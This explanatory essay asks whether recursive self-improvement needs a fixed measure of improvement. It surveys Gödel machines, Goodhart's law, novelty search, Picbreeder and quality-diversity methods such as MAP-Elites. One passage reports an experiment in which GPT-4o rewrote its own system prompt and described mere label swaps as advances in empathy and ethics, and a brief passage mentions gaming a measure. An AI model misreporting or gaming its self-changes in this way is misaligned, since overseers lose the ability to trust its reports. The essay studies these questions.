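# Can recursive self-improvement proceed without a well-defined measure of improvement?

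## What does it mean to improve without a measure of improvement?

In recursive self-improvement, the improvements a system keeps help it make further improvements. The system may be a neural network that trains on data it has generated, a program that edits its own source code, or a language model (a network that produces text) together with its harness, the code that manages the model's prompts, tools and memory. Ordinary machine learning also produces better systems, but its learning procedure stays as its designers wrote it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the defining requirement that an improvement expand the system's capacity to improve, not only its performance on tasks. Under the test in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a successor must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed,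 or a greater one with the same resources. A system can look impressive and still fail this test, since a given level of skill may take less work to reach while the next step up remains just as hard.

A recursively self-improving system has to keep some changes and drop others. This seems to require a measure of improvement, but some researchers deny that it does.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes self-improvement as a closed loop in which the system proposes a change, evaluates it, keeps it if it succeeds, and starts the next cycle in its modified form. Suppose the system is a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. Its improver, the part that proposes changes to the system, drafts a standing instruction to rerun every program after editing it. On the same hundred programming problems, the old agent solves 61 and the modified agent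 solves 64, so the instruction stays and the modified agent drafts the next change.

The count of solved problems is the obvious measure here, but other parts of the loop also depend on a measure. The loop needs a rule for whether a rise from 61 to 64 is enough to accept a change, and whether 62 would have been. Someone also had to choose the hundred problems, and something must determine when the loop stops. Only the proposal step can do without a measure, because proposals can be random.

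### Selecting changes and checking the result

An objective is a quantity, stated in advance, that a search is designed to increase. A selection signal is whatever determines in practice which changes are kept, whether or not anyone calls it an objective. In the coding example, the two are the same. An audit is a separate evaluation that plays no part in choosing the changes and that an observer uses to judge whether the system improved.

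*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates how far the signal and the audit can diverge when a system is offered 99 changes, none of which makes any real difference. Each test score contains some random error, and the loop accepts a change whenever its score beats the current best. The second score has a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on, so the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the final score will on average exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error. An audit with fresh tasks and an unbiased grader would find an average gain of zero. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they seldom are in a real loop, and if they were perfectly correlated, no changes would be accepted. Still,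 the coding agent's rise from 61 to 64 could easily be this kind of luck.

Conversely, an observer can measure improvement in a loop that doesn't select for it. The loop might accept every proposal, and so have no selection signal, while an observer audits the outcome and finds that the system happened to improve. Or it might select for something else, as novelty search does when it keeps whatever differs from its earlier finds. An observer can still check whether any of those finds solves a given problem.

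In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six language models worked without an external objective, repeatedly rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. In one version of the experiment, the instructions asked for a "better" self and let the model decide what that meant. With no benchmark, the selection signal was the model's own decision to commit or discard each draft. Across all versions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 71.6% of its drafts and declared itself finished in all nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, discarded 3.6% and declared itself finished in one of nine.

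Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds. The prompt settled at 200 to 300 words while its vocabulary kept turning over. At round 50 the model justified its edit as an advance in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation; the edit had mostly replaced labels and adjectives, "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", inside the same eight sections. When a filter lets nearly everything through, the fact that a change survived it is very weak evidence that the change helped. (Nor does a high rejection rate prove the reverse, since a fussy judge can be fussy about the wrong things.)

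### Why "better" needs an ordering

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainest formal definition of improvement. A function J assigns a score to every program, and a candidate q is a strict improvement over the current program p if J(q) > J(p), where > is a strict order on the scores. In a strict order, no score ranks above itself, and if a ranks above b and b above c, then a ranks above c. Without the second condition, a self-improvement loop could accept a series of changes, each an improvement on the last, and return to the program it started with.

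Suppose a system scores 60 out of 100 on a mathematics test and 80 on a test of factual recall, then changes itself and scores 75 and 70. Whether it has improved depends on how much weight each test gets. If mathematics has weight w and recall has weight 1 − w, the change is worth 15w − 10(1 − w) points, which is positive when w is above 0.4 and negative when it is below. An owner who wants the system to help with proofs and one who wants it to answer factual questions could therefore disagree about whether it improved, without either being mistaken.

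A loop can avoid the weights by accepting a change only if it raises at least one score and lowers none. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. It gives a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others, including the invented pair, unranked. A loop that follows this rule will never accept a loss in one ability for a gain in another, even when nearly everyone would welcome the trade.

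Measures of improvement differ in how fully they rank systems. A fixed score, such as a count of solved problems, ranks any two systems unless they tie. A pass-or-fail condition, such as a proof checker's verdict, ranks passes above failures but does not rank the passes against each other. Relative comparison, such as winning a game, needs no score, but it can produce a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no assignment of numbers to the three moves reproduces the results. The measure may also change during the run, as when the system revises its own tests, so that each round has its own ordering. Selection may also work through survival or novelty alone. An animal that leaves descendants has not met a standard that anyone set, and a candidate that differs from all earlier ones may still be useless.

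If the measure changes between rounds, a system can get worse overall even though every round counts as an improvement. Suppose mathematics has a weight of 0.6 in the first round, so the invented system gains 5 points by moving from 60 in mathematics and 80 in recall to 75 and 70. Before the second round, the weight of mathematics drops to 0.3. A new change takes the system to 58 in mathematics and 79 in recall, which is a gain of 1.2 points under the new weights. After two accepted changes, the system is worse at both subjects than when it started.

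*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, says that a system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". Under this definition, improvement without an evaluator is a contradiction. But the requirement is easy to meet, because any process that discards some changes has a filter of some kind. The remaining disagreement is about whether the filter must be fixed and stated in advance, and whether it has to track the ability that people care about.

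### From Good's argument to a formal machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) gave the idea its classic form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines". Good called the expected result an intelligence explosion.

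The definition avoids the weighting problem because a machine that surpasses people at everything is ahead of them under any weights. But the argument then turns to machines that surpass other machines, and it includes no measure for that comparison. One ultraintelligent machine could be stronger than another at mathematics and weaker at recall.

A lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, presents the machine of its title as, in a certain sense, a formal version of Good's remarks. The design is a theoretical one by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and it takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formulas can refer to themselves. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the initial software has two parts that run side by side. The solver acts in the environment and may be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for rewrites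 of the whole software, itself included, and for proofs that they are worth making. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the costs and rewards of actions, whatever is known about the environment, the initial software, and a utility function u. A typical choice is

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

This is the total reward r the machine can expect from now until its life ends at T, given its state s and the state of its environment. The probability distribution μ governs how the environment responds.

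The searcher works through programs that generate proofs, and it pairs each attempted proof with a candidate rewrite called the switch program. It is looking for one kind of result, the target theorem. In simplified notation the theorem reads

$$u(\text{run the switch program now}) > u(\text{leave the software as it is})$$

If the searcher finds a proof with enough time left to act on it, the switch program runs and may replace any part of the software. The right-hand side is the value of leaving the software alone and continuing to search, so it already includes the value of any better rewrite the search might later find. A proof of the theorem therefore shows that making this change is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to u and provided that the axioms are consistent.

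The proof only has to establish which utility is greater, and this can be easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine may plainly be worth the moment the edit takes. So the machine needs an ordering of the utilities, but often not their exact values. That ordering comes from u, however, which is among the axioms from the start. Without u, there would be no utilities to compare in the target theorem. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only with one that is provably better according to the old one.

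The Gödel machine's design does not tie its utility function u to intelligence. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment that rewards repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which counts as an improvement under u but is not the kind of improvement Good had in mind.

A machine that requires proof must also pass over every beneficial rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that for some measures, this kind of requirement misses infinitely many real improvements. They also prove, more generally, that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a candidate program that runs the test on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the test accepts it and the right answer if the test rejects it. This is a worst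 case, so it doesn't rule out useful tests in restricted settings. But it shows that a measure can have an exact definition that no one can apply in every case.

Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, therefore use tests instead of proofs. A test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and it can rise without the goal getting any closer. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become less reliable once people or programs optimise for it. Moser and colleagues cite four variants that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Choosing the highest scores also selects the luckiest errors, as in the loop of 99 worthless proposals (regressional); a relationship that holds over the ordinary range may fail at the extremes (extremal); raising the proxy may do nothing for the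 goal if the proxy never caused it (causal); and someone may game the measure (adversarial). Moser and colleagues add an example that involves no gaming. A program solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the test's time limit on all of them, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

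### Three answers

The simplest answer is that self-improvement requires a fixed measure. The Gödel machine has an initial utility function, and any replacement must be justified under it. *From Grind to Grasp* similarly calls for observers to use the same outer evaluator for all the generations they compare. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey reports that self-improvement has been strongest where formal checkers supply the signal and weakest where systems assess themselves. This pattern fits the answer, although fields with formal checkers also differ from other fields in many other ways.

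Others hold that objectives obstruct ambitious search. The early steps towards a distant goal may look nothing like the goal, so a search that ranks them by resemblance to it will discard steps it needs. Research on open-endedness starts from this idea. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes an open-ended system as one that keeps inventing new, interesting and increasingly complex things without a fixed objective, but its experiments on self-modifying agents relied on fixed evaluation protocols. Evidence for this view would be a search that did well with its objective removed, along with an explanation of what selected the changes instead.

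The measure might also develop along with the system, through harder tests, stronger opponents or better judges. This raises the same difficulty as the mathematics and recall scores did under shifting weights. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that once a loop changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, and a rising curve may reflect only the change of judge. Anyone who defends this answer has to show that the later system is better by some standard that did not change with it, or explain why no such standard is necessary.

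## Can a search reach a goal it ignores?

The case against objectives starts from deception, which occurs when raising a score leads a search away from the goal the score stands for. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. The fingers come free only after the person pushes them together, which looks like the wrong direction.

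The same difficulty can arise when evolving robots to solve a maze. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm, which copies the best candidates with small random changes and discards the rest, scores each robot by how close it finishes to the exit. Robots that end up in a dead end just behind the exit score well, but the only open route begins by leading away from the exit. Robots that manage the first few turns of that route score worse than those stuck in the dead end, so the algorithm discards them. A robot that reaches the exit gets the highest possible score, but the score misjudges unfinished attempts, which are all the search has to choose from for most of a run. The discarded robots were stepping stones, solutions that are useful because of what can be built from them, whatever their own score.

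Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score will not solve it in a reasonable time. Following the score therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition. How common such problems are, and whether anything else works better on them, are empirical questions.

### Searching for novelty

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) proposed replacing the score with a measure of how much a candidate's behaviour differs from behaviours already found in the search. Before running the algorithm, called novelty search, someone has to choose a behaviour descriptor, the features used to determine whether two candidates differ. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the point where the robot ended up, so two robots that finish in the same place count as identical even if they took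 different routes.

The algorithm runs each candidate and records its descriptor. It then finds the candidate's k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to those neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the distance between two descriptors. The most novel candidates reproduce with random changes, and the cycle repeats. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold also joins the archive, which discourages the search from revisiting what it has already found. In the 2008 experiments, k was 15. The threshold fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition to the archive, and rose by 20% if more than four candidates were added within 2,500 evaluations.

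Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 6) and (8, 0). A robot that stops at (0, 3) is 3 units from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 3. A robot that stops at (8, 6) is 6 units from one neighbour and 8 from the other, so its novelty is 7. If the exit is at (0, 4), a distance score would rank the robot at (0, 3) higher, while novelty search ranks the one at (8, 6) higher. Once that robot is in the archive, the next one to stop at (8, 6) has neighbours at distances of 0 and 6, so its novelty is only 3. Because novelty falls as a behaviour is repeated, the search does not stay at a dead end for long.

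### Mazes and a walking robot

In the maze experiments, small neural networks steered the robots, using six distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed to the goal. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, a method that starts with simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They compared choosing parents by novelty, by closeness to the goal, and by random scores. They ran each method 40 times on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, and counted a maze as solved if a robot finished within five units of the goal. For the 2011 paper, they also removed two outer walls from the harder maze and ran novelty search and search by distance 100 times each.

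| Parents chosen by | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for search using the distance score. On the hard maze, the distance score was no more useful than random numbers, while the successful novelty runs took 35,109 evaluations on average, with a standard deviation nearly as large.

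The 2011 paper adds a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot has 15 seconds to walk as far as it can. Its only sensors detect whether each foot is touching the ground. Early candidates all fall over, and a distance score favours those that fall furthest, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search compared candidates by the position of the robot's centre of mass, recorded once a second so that gaits with different timing would count as different. Over 50 runs of each method, the best walkers averaged 4.04 metres under novelty search and 2.88 metres under the distance score. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres. Results also varied more under novelty search, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04.

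Lehman and Stanley still used the goal in all of these experiments. They checked every maze robot against it to know when to stop, and to compare the walkers they had to pick out the one that went furthest in each run. Novelty search itself rewards a robot at the exit only for being in an unusual place, and it rewards the next robot to arrive there less. Novelty guided selection, while the goal was a separate test of success. Without that test, a successful run on the hard maze would have produced about 35,000 robots with no way to tell which had solved it. A system that improved itself by this kind of exploration would also need a way to recognise which of its discoveries to adopt.

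### Picbreeder and the case against ambitious goals

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) generalize from results like these, arguing that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". Humans, for example, descend from something like a flatworm, but a breeder who selected flatworms for their likeness to people could not have told which ones to breed. They add that progress toward a single fixed goal eventually stops, either at a dead end if the goal is deceptive or at the goal itself if it is not. In their view, evolution, mathematics, art and technology have kept producing new things because no single goal governs any of them. Stanley and Lehman developed the argument for general readers in their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*.

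The second half of the dilemma applies only to goals that a search can complete. "Prove harder theorems than last year" is an objective that no one will ever finish. A field can also have goals without having one overall goal. Mathematicians spend years trying to prove particular theorems, and Lehman and Stanley themselves credit cultural progress partly to the variety of individual aims.

Their best-documented example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. Each picture came from a small neural network that turned the coordinates of every point into a shade or colour. A visitor picked favourites from a screen of variants, the software mutated them, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue from. Faces, cars and butterflies appeared this way, although their immediate ancestors usually looked like something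 else. Visitors who set out to breed a particular kind of picture were often frustrated. Lehman and Stanley also cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Stanley set finished Picbreeder images as targets for the site's own evolutionary algorithm, which could not re-evolve them effectively.

Later work found that a target one search method failed to reach was easy for another. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search for known Picbreeder images does better when it also keeps a diverse set of solutions. It also reports that gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights in whatever direction reduces the error, works well if the network's layout is fixed beforehand. But gradient descent had the finished picture to copy, and someone had to discover that picture first.

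The copies also differ from the originals internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull, one from Picbreeder and one trained by gradient descent to copy it. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, whereas changes to the copy's weights tend to garble the image.

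In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether this difference affects later learning. They repeatedly trained each network on one part of its image, towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the part left out of training. The damage was much smaller in the Picbreeder networks than in the gradient-trained ones, as long as the variation suited the Picbreeder networks' structure. In a simpler test on a V-shaped curve, a well-organised network also broke down if the new target was too far from the old one.

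This matters for self-improvement, which depends on how easy the next change is to make as well as on the current score. Scoring the two skull networks by their pictures would not distinguish them. But comparing the networks does not isolate the effect of having no goal, because the Picbreeder networks also came from a different algorithm and from human choices. Lehman and Stanley attribute the Picbreeder networks' structure partly to those choices, because visitors favoured networks whose mutations gave varied and interesting pictures, and this preference was a selection signal even though no one wrote it down.

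Earle and colleagues replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, and gave them no explicit objective. The researchers judged the human archive of 9,758 published images more diverse and evocative than the models' archive. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the models moved in smaller steps. In another version, where every selection was random, the archive scored 0.610 on the researchers' measure of visual diversity, against 0.614 when the models chose. The models' choices did somewhat better at producing recognisable objects (0.087 against 0.082). Removing the goal evidently does little by itself, and much depends on who or what does the choosing.

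### What the behaviour descriptor gives away

Novelty search selects candidates using a behaviour descriptor, which people choose with the task in mind. Lehman and Stanley say they described maze robots by their final position because reaching a location was what mattered. When they used the distance-to-goal score as the descriptor instead, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor treats robots at equal distances from the goal as the same, even on opposite sides of the maze, so it can fail to distinguish a robot on the right route from one in a dead end.

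A cruder descriptor need not be so harmful. Dividing the hard maze into a four-by-four grid meant that the search could distinguish only 16 behaviours. It still found solutions, although it needed 117,107 evaluations on average. Each square groups nearby places, so the search can still detect when a robot reaches a new part of the maze.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, studied the descriptor with a simple artificial problem in which the search had to move a point from one corner of a 100-by-100 grid to the opposite corner. Each candidate also included three other points that did not affect success. When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed to find the goal within two million evaluations. With two irrelevant points instead of three, 21 runs failed. With only the relevant point, the search needed 63,440 evaluations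 on average. Novelty search cannot distinguish irrelevant differences from useful ones, so it explores both just as readily.

Kistemaker and Whiteson then halved the number of behaviours by folding the grid so that overlapping cells counted as the same. Folding along the diagonal from the start to the goal merged cells that were equally far from the goal, and cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Folding along the other diagonal merged the goal with the start, so a point that reached the goal looked the same as one that had stayed at the start, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. Both folded grids have the same number of behaviours, and the difference in results comes entirely from whether the descriptor merges candidates with similar prospects.

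Kistemaker and Whiteson define those prospects as the probability that a candidate's descendants will reach a given fitness score. They note the irony that novelty search, which was meant to be independent of fitness, relies on knowledge about it. It requires less knowledge than a good score does, because the designer has to know which features affect success but not how they affect it. Someone who knows that position matters in a maze can use novelty search without knowing which way to turn.

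Even this weaker knowledge can be hard to get. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared a descriptor that used only the robot's final position with one that recorded eight positions along its path. The final-position descriptor worked better on the medium maze, and there was no significant difference on the hard one. On a new, star-shaped maze it did substantially worse, which their theory had not predicted. They suspect that many robots got stuck in the maze's narrow corridors and ended up in nearly the same place by different routes, so the routes carried useful information.

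### When there are too many ways to differ

In *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019), Doncieux and colleagues argue that novelty search, run for long enough, behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is useful because no one can sample behaviours directly. A program can generate random networks, but many of them will do much the same thing, such as driving into the nearest wall. Novelty search corrects for this by not rewarding common behaviour.

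If the model is right, the method will work poorly when there are too many possible outcomes. Suppose the goal occupies one of 400 equal squares on the floor of a maze, 20 along each side. Uniform sampling will hit it after 400 tries on average. If the descriptor has four independent numbers instead of two, each divided into 20 intervals, there are 160,000 cells, and the average rises to 160,000 tries. Opening the maze's outer walls has a similar effect because the empty space outside adds practically endless new places to stop. This could explain a fall in the success rate from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100.

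A result from Lehman and Stanley seems to contradict this. When they recorded a robot's position 200 times during each run, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the hard maze about as efficiently as before. They credit NEAT, which tries simple networks first and so reaches orderly behaviour before chaotic behaviour. Kistemaker and Whiteson argue instead that a robot's earlier positions in that maze correlate strongly with its final one, so the extra numbers did little to distinguish robots that finished in similar positions. On either explanation, the length of a descriptor is a poor guide to how many behaviours a search has to cover.

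*BR-NS* (2021) describes a separate problem with measurement. Novelty search usually relies on straight-line distance to judge how different two behaviours are, and this becomes unreliable in complex behaviour spaces with many dimensions. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) points out that a search of a large space can spend most of its effort in regions that will never lead anywhere promising.

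A common remedy is to bring the goal back in. Dinh and Wilikofsky (2012), in *NOVELEAT*, describe a formula from Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez that mixes the two signals:

$$\text{score} = (1 - w)\cdot\text{fitness} + w\cdot\text{novelty}$$

Cuccu and Gomez got the best performance with w between 0.4 and 0.9, so a mixture beat either signal alone in their task. The right proportion seems to depend on the problem. Dinh and Wilikofsky tried three weightings on robots that had to find lights in a walled room, and the one that favoured fitness gave the best behaviour. With equal weights, most of the robots drove straight into a wall. These were informal student experiments, judged largely by watching the robots. MAP-Elites, a later method, needs no weighting because it compares scores only between candidates that behave alike.

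### Minimal criteria and bounded worlds

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, minimal criteria novelty search, relies less on the goal. A candidate that fails some basic test gets a novelty score of zero, and the rest compete on novelty as usual. In the maze with missing walls, the test might disqualify any robot that goes outside. They compare this to nature, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce to continue their lineages. Kistemaker and Whiteson cite evidence that the method can speed up the search. The test does reintroduce a measure, but because it is only pass-or-fail, it can't steer the candidates that pass into a dead end. It must be easy enough for some early candidates to pass, because if they all fail, they all score zero and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

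Their other reply is that a bounded world limits the number of pointless novelties. There are only so many simple ways to fall over. Once a search has tried them, the robot has to stay upright to do anything new, and later it has to walk. On this view, the environment pushes the search towards competence, as a score otherwise would. The maze results give this some support, since novelty search did well with all the walls in place and badly once two were removed.

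But boundaries do not guarantee that the new behaviour will be worth having. Lehman and Stanley concede that a search could go on forever producing robots that stop at very slightly different points in the same maze, which few people would find interesting. Even within boundaries, novelty search does not reliably reach hard goals. In tests on 360 random enclosed mazes, it solved significantly more than the distance score or random selection did, but all three methods got worse as the shortest route to the goal grew longer. None could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps.

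*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) argues that novelty search favours evolvable candidates, those whose mutated copies behave in many different ways, because they are more likely to have novel offspring. The effect continues even after the search has reached the limits of its behaviour space. Uniform sampling describes only where the candidates end up, and two networks that stop at the same point may differ greatly in how a small change would affect their behaviour. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than solving a maze is, because the search produces candidates that are easier to improve, but the improver itself does not get better.

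### Is novelty just another objective?

Designers write the formula for novelty before the run, and the search favours candidates that score higher on it, so in that sense novelty is an objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where a search should go, whereas novelty depends on where the search has already been and favours no particular place. This difference explains why a dead end cannot trap novelty search for long, but novelty search still has a selection signal.

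The runs with random scores come closest to such a process. They used the same networks, mutations and mazes, but chose parents at random. On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and random selection in 4, so the search could succeed reliably without measuring distance to the goal, but not without some signal for choosing parents. Random selection solved the easier medium maze in 21 of 40 runs, so an easy goal may need no selection signal, as long as someone checks whether a robot has reached it.

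## Does keeping many different solutions replace a target?

Novelty search gives a fast walker no advantage over a slow one that ends up somewhere just as unusual. Quality-diversity search restores the performance score but uses it only to compare candidates that behave similarly. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes the aim as a collection that is as varied as possible, in which each member is as good as its kind allows. Lehman and Stanley built the first algorithm of this type in 2011 by adding local competition to novelty search.

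The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune presented as a simpler alternative in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). Mouret's page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists Google's AlphaEvolve and Meta's Llama 3 among the projects that have used it. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses it inside a self-improvement loop to evolve the problems a language model trains on.

### How MAP-Elites works

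A user chooses a score and a few descriptors, then divides the range of each descriptor into intervals to make a grid of cells. For walking robots, the score might be speed and the descriptors height and weight. With three intervals for each descriptor, there are nine cells. The algorithm generates some random robots, measures them, and puts each in the cell that matches its height and weight. It keeps only the fastest robot in each cell.

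It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, copies the robot there with random changes, and measures the child. If the child's cell is empty, the child fills it. If another robot is already there, the child replaces it only if the child is faster.

Suppose the parent is tall and heavy, with a speed of 6. Its first child is heavy but of medium height, with a speed of 2. An algorithm that ranked all robots by speed would probably drop this child, but MAP-Elites keeps it because no other robot occupies the cell for its height and weight. A second child is tall and heavy, with a speed of 5. MAP-Elites discards it, even though it is more than twice as fast as its sibling, because the faster parent already holds that cell.

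People choose the score, the descriptors and the size of the cells, but the procedure never compares robots in different cells, so it avoids the weighting problem that arose with the mathematics and recall scores. If we treat the whole archive as the system and the best speed in each cell as a separate score, with an empty cell ranking lowest, then every accepted change raises one score and lowers none, so it is a Pareto improvement. A loop that keeps a single system has to refuse worthwhile trades if it accepts only Pareto improvements, but an archive can keep both systems. The guarantee that each change is a Pareto improvement assumes accurate measurements. If the scores contain random error, each cell will tend to keep the robot with the luckiest measurement.

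### Three measures of an archive

The Pareto rule ranks successive states of one archive, but it often cannot rank the archives from two different runs. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the three usual measures: coverage, which is the number of filled cells; the best score anywhere in the archive; and the QD-score, which adds up the scores in all the filled cells. In its simplest form, the QD-score is

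$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{filled cells}} f_i$$

where fᵢ is the score of the solution in cell i. Here are three invented runs on the nine-cell grid.

| Run | Speeds in the filled cells | Coverage | Best score | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in every cell | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| C | 10, 6, 3 | 3 | 10 | 19 |

Run C is best for someone who needs a single fast robot, and run A is best for someone who needs a robot of every size. Run B has the highest QD-score, but this depends on where the scale starts. If every robot received five extra points for staying upright, the totals would be 63, 60 and 34, and run A would come first. MAP-Elites would have made the same decisions, because the bonus changes no comparison within a cell. The benchmarking paper rescales the scores before adding them, which sets the starting point by convention.

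*Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) defines the objective of a quality-diversity algorithm as maximising the QD-score, the sum of the scores of all the solutions it keeps. On this reading, the search has a single target. MAP-Elites never calculates this sum, but as long as scores are positive, every change it accepts increases the total. The sum gives every grid cell equal weight, and *Quality Diversity* acknowledges that this assumes all parts of the behaviour space matter equally. Whoever designs the grid therefore sets how much each kind of behaviour counts, perhaps without noticing.

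### Detours and spare solutions

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on a pattern-recognition task, giving both the same number of evaluations. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites did better even at finding the single best neural network, which was the ordinary algorithm's only objective. When they traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen networks in the archive, they found that the lineages passed through many regions of the grid. A search confined to one region might never have found those intermediate networks. Mouret and Clune described the data as preliminary.

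Video games provided a harder test. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) introduced Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of situations in a game. The program shrinks each frame to a coarse image and groups frames that then look alike into one cell. For each cell, it stores the best route found so far and replaces that route when it finds one that is shorter or scores more. To explore, it picks a cell, restores the game saved there and acts at random. A second phase trains a neural network on the best routes so that the network can still play when the game does not respond predictably.

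On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. On *Pitfall* it averaged 6,954, where earlier methods scored nothing under the same rules. Go-Explore could restore a saved game, a large advantage that many tasks do not offer. But the archive also helped in a simulation where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for succeeding. Another method used the same cells and earned a bonus for visiting unfamiliar ones, but it never completed the task in a billion frames of training, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used.

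An archive can also help when conditions change after the search ends. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a stock of gaits and then damaged the robot. The score was how far the robot walked in five seconds. The descriptor recorded the proportion of time each leg touched the ground, rounded to one of five values, so the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials over about two weeks, the archive held roughly 13,000 gaits.

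The damaged robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed in the archive, used the result to revise the predictions for similar gaits, and then chose another. It stopped when a gait reached 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the archive. With a leg missing, the robot reached a median of 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait.

In simulation, Cully and colleagues also removed each of the robot's legs in turn and compared how fast it could walk after 17 trials with several methods. The full method reached 0.26 metres per second. Two established methods that adjusted the gait's 36 parameters directly reached 0.04 and 0.02, and only 0.08 and 0.06 after 150 trials. Picking gaits from the archive at random reached 0.21 after 17 trials, so the archive accounted for most of the advantage.

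The direct methods did not use the 40 million earlier trials, so the budgets were unequal. A search for the single fastest gait could have used those trials too, but it would have given the robot only one gait, which relied on six working legs. The archive contained slower gaits that barely used the missing leg, and these were the best available after the damage.

However, the archive could only help with damage that its contents covered. In tests of a robotic arm under 14 kinds of damage, every run reached the target for 12 of them. For the other two, the success rates were 60% and 80%, because the arm needed postures outside the archive. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the descriptor, which recorded only where the gripper ended up.

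### Language models as judges of quality and diversity

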